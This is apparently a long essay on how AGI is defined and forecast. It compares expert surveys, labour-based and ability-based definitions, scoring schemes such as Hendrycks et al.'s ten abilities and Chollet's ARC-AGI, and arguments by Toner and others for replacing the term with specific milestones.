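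One advantage of asking about jobs is that people who disagree about how a machine mind would work can still give a date for the same event. Before giving dates, the survey's respondents chose which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 29% whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. None of the most-cited authors chose brain emulation, compared with 46% of the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

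Asking about jobs may also have led fewer people to reject the whole idea. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of voters at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary said machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The audience and the kind of question were different, so the comparison with 4.1% is only suggestive. Some people rejected the survey outright, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, who refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

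If sceptics like Dreyfus were more likely to decline to answer, the survey's dates would be too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply and got three more answers. Two gave dates earlier than their group's median and the third gave a date 55 years later than it, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were more likely to decline.

Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify how much they meant by "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Machines that replaced every driver, cashier and cleaner would affect a huge number of workers but only a few of the professions on a list like Nilsson's. Two respondents who agreed about everything machines will be able to do could therefore give different years if one counted professions and the other counted workers.

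### Ninety per cent of tasks, or roughly all of them

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) tried to fix several of these problems in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. They received 524 responses, about 20%, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts for human-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as the point when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks were those in O*NET, a large database of what each occupation involves, and respondents were to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans.

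The definition replaces "most" with 90% and the "typical human" with someone who does the task for a living. The second change matters because a typical human can't perform surgery, so a machine could be better at it than one and still be no use to a hospital. The definition also fixes the year of the comparison, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools. But it leaves out cost and doesn't specify whether to weight a task by the number of people who do it. Müller and Bostrom's doubt about "most" therefore still applies, because it's unclear what the 90% is a percentage of.

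The 50% date was 2060. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 2058 for AI Impacts' 2016 survey, reanalysed with the same method, and conclude that researchers' views had been stable. This is hard to know because the definition had also changed. The 2016 respondents were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would almost certainly also beat the median worker at 90% of tasks, so the 2019 condition was easier to meet, and consistent forecasters should have given it an earlier date if nothing else had changed. Either researchers had become less optimistic over those three years, offsetting the easier condition, or they paid little attention to the wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because the definitions differ.

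Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison by asking 2016 respondents about the original definition again. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

A later set of interviews used a more demanding threshold but excluded physical work. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) defined human-level AI as a system that can do "roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human", which also adds a condition on cost. This is close to FutureSearch's tracker definition, except that its threshold is "roughly 100%" instead of "most" and it doesn't require better quality or greater speed.

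McLean's interviewees often told him the definition was dumb, named one they preferred and answered using that. An interviewer can notice this, ask what the person means and record the answer. In a questionnaire, the same person might answer a different question, and the organisers couldn't tell. McLean selected for a range of opinions, but nobody from MIRI was available and all 17 interviewees took the idea of existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews are more useful for their arguments than for the predicted dates.

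### Can machines take the work without the intelligence?

The main objection to labour definitions, made by Aguilera Briones, is that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without thinking as well as they do. It can also match human thought on a task nobody pays for.

Machines can take over much of the work people do without thinking, as they have in farming. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, roughly 80% of the workforce was in agriculture two centuries ago, and only a few percent is now. If someone in the early 1800s had defined AGI as machines that could do most of the work of their day, tractors and combine harvesters, which nobody thinks are intelligent, would have come close to meeting the definition.

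Defenders can exclude tractors by requiring autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does, or by counting only cognitive work. Neither fully answers the objection. People once added up columns of figures for a living, and calculators took over that cognitive work without understanding anything. Ryan Greenblatt, one of McLean's interviewees, thinks something similar could happen on a much larger scale. He gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. They might do all the cognitive tasks in very different ways from us.

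Whether the cheapness part of the objection applies depends on how the definition is worded. A company might replace its receptionists with a recorded menu that serves callers worse, because the menu costs almost nothing. That would not count under a definition that requires machines to be better as well as cheaper, like the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Such replacements are a bigger problem for anyone who measures progress by counting lost jobs.

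Unpaid activities are probably a smaller problem for a labour definition than they seem. People raise their own children and look after elderly parents without pay, but others do similar work for wages. Nilsson's sample of jobs, for example, included home health aides. Most mental abilities have a paid use somewhere, but a labour definition misjudges their relative importance, because an ability that few employers pay for hardly counts, however hard it is to build.

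Nilsson's original claim that human-level AI could do most paid work also has a problem. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, imagined Google with an unlimited supply of language models as capable as graduates. He doubted that they could run the company, because Google would soon run out of people to supervise them, and language models can't build phones or maintain servers. Nilsson could reply that real graduates learn and some become supervisors, which is why he asked for educable systems. But then his argument depends heavily on learning, which a definition that mentions only jobs leaves out.

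The usual defence of labour definitions is that forecasting consequences doesn't require measuring thought. A paralegal who loses her job to a machine is no better off if the machine wasn't really reasoning. Even Aguilera Briones accepts that a labour definition may be appropriate for forecasting effects on work, as long as nobody presents it as a direct measurement of cognition. This seems right, so the objection rules out labour definitions as theories of intelligence but not as conditions for a forecast.

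Still, the forecast doesn't include the consequences. Foresight Institute points to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that people could still gain from trading with machines that were better than them at everything. Suppose a machine can write 10 letters or check 100 accounts in an hour, while a person can write 2 letters or check 5 accounts. In the time it takes to write one letter, the machine could check 10 accounts but the person only 2.5, so it makes sense for the person to write letters while the machine checks accounts. The person keeps a job, but it may not be a good one, because nobody would pay them more for an hour than a machine would charge for the same two letters, which is a fifth of the price of a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $50, they could earn up to $10 an hour. If it costs $1, they could earn up to 20 cents. The economist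 Robin Hanson, whom Foresight Institute quotes, describes technologists as expecting something like the second case, with machines doing almost all jobs for less than people need to live on. Both cases could meet the same labour definition.

A labour definition may give too late a date for some of the consequences people worry about, because they have little to do with employment. Richard Ngo, also interviewed by McLean, expects AI to remain much better at short tasks than at long ones. He thinks that by the time a system can work alone for a month, as many jobs would require, it will already have published papers in theoretical physics. If he is right, AI could become able to do most paid work years after it starts making scientific discoveries or becomes capable of something dangerous, so anyone who wants to know when those abilities will arrive would need forecasts about them specifically.

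## Defining AGI by mental abilities or by learning

Many researchers think general intelligence is a property of the system itself, just as an engineer is no less intelligent after retiring. They think people should look for it by testing the system rather than by watching the labour market, because wages and laws can change while the machine stays the same.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone brings in billions without being generally intelligent. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) notes that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, though book and film sales and the success of chief executives may partly reflect them.

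People who agree on testing the system still disagree about what to test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child knows less and makes mistakes an adult would avoid, but adapts quickly to new situations. An ability definition compares what a system can do now with what people can do, so the child would score well below the adult. The child might score higher than the adult under a learning definition, which is based on how well a system handles tasks that are new to it.

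### A hundred points for ten abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the most detailed ability definition so far. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. Two of the 33 had also co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which called the term "not very useful" that March.

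"A Definition of AGI" makes "versatility and proficiency" testable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities from psychology. In over a century of mental testing, psychologists have found that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that scores on some tests are especially closely related. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would explain these patterns. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines the results of many such analyses. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

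Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability into narrower ones. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking unrelated things, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things word for word. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models.

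| Ability (10 points each) | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
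| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the net that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

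The definition specifies tasks, and the sample questions only illustrate them. Anyone can grade a system on the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on the sample questions, but two graders can give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

The 57% score is now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

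One reason for caution about the whole scheme is that its list of abilities comes from factor analysis, which finds the abilities on which people differ. It reveals little about abilities that nearly everyone has, and a machine may lack some of those. Correlations between abilities in people also may not hold in machines. A person with an enormous vocabulary must have a working long-term memory, but GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for storing new memories.

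The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, not a typical person with a degree. But the battery leaves out motor skills and touch, and its sample tasks assume an English speaker.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. Most jobs need specialised know-how as well as general ability, so a system that scores 100% might be like a very bright graduate on the first day at a law firm. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. The tracker definition is much closer to Replacement AI than to their definition of AGI, although it leaves out physical work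 and requires only "most" tasks.

### When an average hides a gap

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its average is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%.$$

A system that scores 90% but lacks long-term memory storage would make a poor project manager. Someone would have to explain again every morning who the client was, what the team had agreed and which of yesterday's mistakes to avoid. Most jobs depend on what the worker learned last week, so the system could be unable to do most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example, warning that such a system would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

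The number of jobs the gap would block depends on how well workarounds perform. Developers can feed a model a long record of earlier work each time it starts, or let it search through notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they become too expensive and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. If one did work well enough, people using an ability definition and people using a labour definition would judge it differently. A psychologist testing memory would want to know whether the system remembered the answer or looked it up, but an employer probably wouldn't care.

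Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a score that penalises gaps. It starts from a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, so a single zero brings the whole score to zero. Lower values are stricter still, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the weakest ability counts. Fourati takes the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the calculation doesn't break down.

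On this measure, the system with nine perfect scores and one zero drops from 90% to under 40%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24% (Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the total in the table). The measure also changes which improvements matter. In Fourati's example, raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% adds only 3 points to its ordinary average but raises its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

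This fixes the problem with the average but creates others. It treats all gaps as equally serious, which they aren't. A person deaf from birth might score close to zero on auditory processing and still be an excellent accountant, and nobody would say they lacked general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing is itself an average, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside that ability, the 60% falls almost to zero, and Fourati concludes that even 24% is generous. But with fine enough divisions, every system and most people would have a zero somewhere, so the drop may only show that the penalty depends on how the abilities are divided. Publishing the whole profile of scores avoids both problems but leaves no single number to forecast.

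### Google DeepMind's levels and what came after

In 2023 Morris and colleagues tried to avoid a single threshold for AGI by rating systems on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. The highest level is "Superhuman", which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises as performance exceeding all humans. To be rated at a given level as a general system, a machine has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Machines are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English prose is compared with that of adults fluent in English.

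Morris and colleagues classified the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched many existing definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Virtuoso AGI". The scheme is appealing partly because it has room for both the view that AGI had arrived and the view that it was far off. Like AI Impacts, they considered feasibility, not adoption.

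Morris and colleagues offered no test for their levels, saying that clear ratings would need a standard set of tasks, which did not yet exist. Their table also has only two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general", so a system that was good at a third of all mental tasks would fit in neither. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead offers several grades of generality, one of which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains.

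Google DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), lists ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would test the system on private questions checked by an independent party. They would give the same questions to a large sample of people under the same conditions and calculate what percentage of them the system beats.

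This gives a profile of ten percentages with no total. Burnell and colleagues also propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, rather than with people skilled at each task, as in the 2023 levels.

That may not be a lower bar, though it sounds like one. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median at everything. If the faculties were independent, only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would be. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but it is still below half. A machine with this seemingly average profile would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

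Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. They think a system that lags behind people on even one faculty would lack human generality, but that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would still need further scrutiny. Anyone using their framework to forecast AGI would first have to add a threshold.

Many of the tests do not exist yet either. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a $200,000 contest, open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, to design tests for the five of the ten faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect scores on the faculties to relate to practical work, since a system that cannot plan will struggle with long projects, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate this. To decide whether to use a system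 for a particular job, they recommend testing it on that job.

### Success in every possible environment

Both lists of ten abilities start from what people can do. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also work for an animal or a machine with an alien mind. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence before settling on their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

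To make this precise, they treat every situation as a game played in turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's success across all such games:

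$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning the rule that produces the observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1.
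- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of $1/1{,}024$, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 for the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

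Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, even in principle, because nobody can calculate $K$ in general. Showing that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

Another problem would remain even with an infinitely fast computer. The length of a program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and gets a large weight. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent optimal, which is a serious flaw in a measure meant to be universal.

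Researchers can approximate the measure by using fewer environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still works if $E$ is a smaller set, such as a set of games. But then whoever chooses the games decides which abilities matter, just as the people who draw up lists of ten abilities do. The formula also contains no human score, so by itself it doesn't give forecasters a "human level" for a machine to reach.

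### Learning a lot from a little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks it did not know before. If two students get the same exam mark, but one revised for a weekend and the other for two years, an ability definition scores them equally. Most people would think the first student was quicker, and Chollet's learning definition captures that difference.

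The definition has four parts besides skill itself. *Scope* is the range of tasks in question. *Priors* are the knowledge a system has before it begins, whether from evolution or its programmers. *Experience* is the practice or data it has had. *Generalisation difficulty* is, roughly, how far a new task differs from anything the system has prepared for. High skill shows little intelligence if programmers built in the answers or the system practised on millions of similar cases. Bennett notes that Chollet's mathematical version also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either. A sceptical character in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that they have never heard of anyone measuring generalisation.

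Chollet's practical answer was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to be new to the test-taker, so memorised answers don't help. To let people and machines start with the same knowledge, the puzzles assume only "Core Knowledge", the basic sense of things like number and geometry that Chollet believes people are born with. They require no language or facts about the world.

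Chollet's test has since gone through several versions, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. Scores on the second, ARC-AGI-2, rose quickly. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025, and the best scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 each. By April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two figures come from different conditions, since the contest rewarded cheap systems, but they show how quickly such a score goes out of date. They also undermine Fourati's argument that GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 supported giving it 24% overall. The similarity between those percentages was probably a coincidence, because the two scales both run from 0 to 100 but are otherwise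 unrelated.

Since Chollet's definition is about efficiency, accuracy alone is not enough. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost per puzzle covers only part of what the definition requires, because it leaves out the experience a model gained in training. A model may solve a puzzle for a few cents after training on much of the internet.

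Aguilera Briones raises the objection that ARC-AGI might measure aptitude at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree that it covers only part of general intelligence, since they put this sort of abstract reasoning under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth a tenth of their total score. A low score on puzzles that ordinary people find easy is good evidence that a system is missing something, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is missing nothing, particularly once companies know what kind of puzzle to prepare for.

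Bennett prefers to define intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited data and energy, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. By this definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This avoids having to weight the tasks, but it often leaves two systems unranked. AI abilities are jagged, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If a machine and a scientist can each do things the other can't, neither counts as more adaptable.

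### Asking researchers about a machine scientist

One recent expert survey also uses scientists as the standard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced capabilities. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The idea came from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and Field chose it because it gives a concrete benchmark but is broad enough to cover various ideas of superhuman AI.

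Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Everyone invited had either published a peer-reviewed paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year after graduating. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers, which is at most ten people. With so few, comparisons between the groups are only suggestive, and because the response rate was low, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

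Field's ability definition is unusual because it requires one kind of work at a level that no person has reached, while Hendrycks and colleagues require a wide range of abilities at the level of an educated adult. A machine could meet Field's condition and fail theirs, perhaps because it could not follow a film or remember last week's conversation. A machine could also pass all their tests without being able to do original science, just as most well-educated adults could.

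Field was studying why experts disagree about risk and did not ask for dates, but the definition still affects what the answers mean. For example, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Safety researchers mostly disagreed, averaging 1.86 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.18 for academics. Anyone who kept to Field's definition was judging how far machines are from beating the world's best scientists. They could agree with the statement and still expect machines to take over most office work within a few years.

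## The case for dropping the term

Because people attach so many different conditions to "AGI", several have proposed dropping the term, each for an independent reason. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term was useful until AI systems got close to what it describes. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and several co-authors object that every definition of AGI contains judgements about what matters. Angshul Majumdar argues mathematically that calling a system AGI means nothing until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

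### When the definitions come apart

In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026), Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did little harm in the early 2000s, when AI programs read zip codes, filtered spam or spotted card fraud, and every version of AGI lay in roughly the same direction. Toner thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. When someone mentions AGI, one listener may think of OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another of AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

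She blames AI's uneven progress, or jaggedness. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to a high schooler to a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose one. In a hypothetical uneven case, machines reach human level at four mental abilities in 2023, 2026, 2028 and 2033, and at physical work in 2045. A definition that requires most of the five abilities would be met in 2028, one that requires all the mental abilities in 2033, and one that requires all five in 2045. If machines instead reached human level at all five between 2028 and 2030, the three dates would differ by at most two years.

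Toner argued in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that this unevenness may last. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. Some jobs depend on knowledge that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in a codebase, but Toner's colleague who manages grants at Georgetown has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Other jobs involve physical work or opponents who try to trick the system.

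Some of her examples are out of date, such as the 2024 models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to count how often two lines crossed. The causes she lists should stay relevant for longer. But she accepts that people who expect automated AI research to fill in the gaps may be right. If they are, AI could meet the remaining definitions in quick succession, and the choice between them would matter less.

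Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, agree that AI is jagged but deny that this makes AGI obsolete. They would define AGI by the "floor" of a system's general abilities and report the unevenness separately. For each task $i$, they calculate $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which the system beats or trails the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the spread of those scores:

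$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z$ is the average score. A system that was equally far ahead of people at everything, or equally far behind, would have an index of 0. As an illustration, they give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on Chollet's original ARC puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowered the index to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to show that AI is becoming less jagged, especially since the mathematics scores compare the models with experts and the puzzle scores compare them with people in general.

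The floor is a coherent idea, but adopting it means choosing one strict definition over the others. It may also be the wrong thing to watch, since Morris and colleagues themselves think a very jagged system could transform society long before its floor reached AGI. If so, a forecast of AGI would be little help in predicting when society will change, which is close to Toner's complaint.

### Arguing about the exact destination

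In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the dispute over defining AGI to people driving to the Bay Area from far away. They can agree on the direction, and only need to argue about their exact destination as they get close. The comparison makes the dispute look less worrying, because the drivers' argument doesn't show that the Bay Area was an incoherent destination.

More than a year earlier, the LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* made the same comparison with a holiday in New York. The travellers easily agree to buy plane tickets, but later they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and then which theatre and seats. The post concludes that people argue about whether AGI exists because we are so close to it.

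Disagreement about what AGI means doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is close. People may also disagree because they never had a clear idea of it. One commenter pointed out that people disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, which presumably doesn't mean that it is near. Better evidence of closeness would be that people agreed on a definition at first and began to disagree as machines approached it. But Gubrud and Goertzel already meant different things by "artificial general intelligence" when machines were nowhere near meeting either definition.

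This objection doesn't defeat Irving's more modest point. But Toner could accept that point too, since she also thinks the word worked well from a distance, and even the New York post ends with a call for more precise definitions. The comparison may also understate how much the disagreement matters. A traveller who ends up in Brooklyn instead of on Broadway can take the subway, while AI might meet two definitions of AGI twenty years apart. The word is good enough for most planning if the gap is a year or two, but if it is decades, anyone planning around AGI has to say which kind they mean.

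### Milestones to use instead

Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" for one of two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests that people who mean this say exactly that, or use "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. That word is just as fuzzy, but she thinks superintelligence is distant enough for the word to point in a useful direction. A *LessWrong linkpost to Toner's essay* disagrees in part, arguing that developers can already see how to reach superintelligence in areas where answers are easy to check. If so, "superintelligence" will soon have the same problem as "AGI".

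Other people use "AGI" to predict a sudden change in how the world works. Toner would like them to name the development they think will cause it. The first two columns of the table give her suggestions, and the third adds what an observer might look for.

| Milestone | Why it might change everything | What an observer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI could improve AI in an accelerating loop | A laboratory that progresses as fast without its human researchers |
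| AI as adaptable as humans | Displaced workers might have no new jobs to move to | Machines that pick up unfamiliar work as readily as people do |
| Self-sufficient AI | Machines would no longer need humans and could dispense with them | Mines, power stations and chip factories that run and repair themselves |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally | People would have to treat it very differently | No agreed test |

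Some of these are no clearer than AGI. The second is a learning-based definition of AGI under another name, and consciousness is at least as hard to define as general intelligence. The other two are more promising.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers it plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. The sharper milestone doesn't produce agreement, but it gives them more specific questions to debate, such as what humanoid robots can do and how much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is missing from any manual.

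A milestone can also be much narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The definition uses "AGI" only to identify the companies trying to build it.

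Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably doubt that any such milestone triggers a sudden change. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they think AGI is not an actionable threshold because AI's effects depend on how it spreads over the long term. If they are right, replacing AGI with a more clearly defined capability would make forecasts easier to score but not much better at predicting when people's lives will change.

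*Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) proposes a rule that people replace "AGI" in arguments with a more precise term. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the word suggests a single event that divides history into before and after. He thinks people who believe in such an event should argue separately that it will happen.

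He also applies the tractor objection to definitions based on labour. He thinks that, taken literally, such a definition would mean we have already reached AGI several times, because machines have repeatedly taken over the valuable work of earlier economies. Listing the tasks that are valuable today would fix this, but he objects that the list would be different next year. Requiring a system to also do all future work would make the definition untestable.

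The objection to a fixed list of tasks seems weak. Zhang and colleagues compared machines with people paid to do each task in 2019, and forecasters can keep using 2019 as the reference year. The list may become less interesting as work changes, but a forecast based on it still has a definite meaning.

### Values inside the definition

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. When a doctor calls a patient healthy, she describes the patient's body and also says it is in a good state. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept too, because deciding which behaviour is intelligent involves deciding which behaviour is desirable. They think AGI is therefore thick as well, and that building a technology raises the further value question of whether it is worth building.

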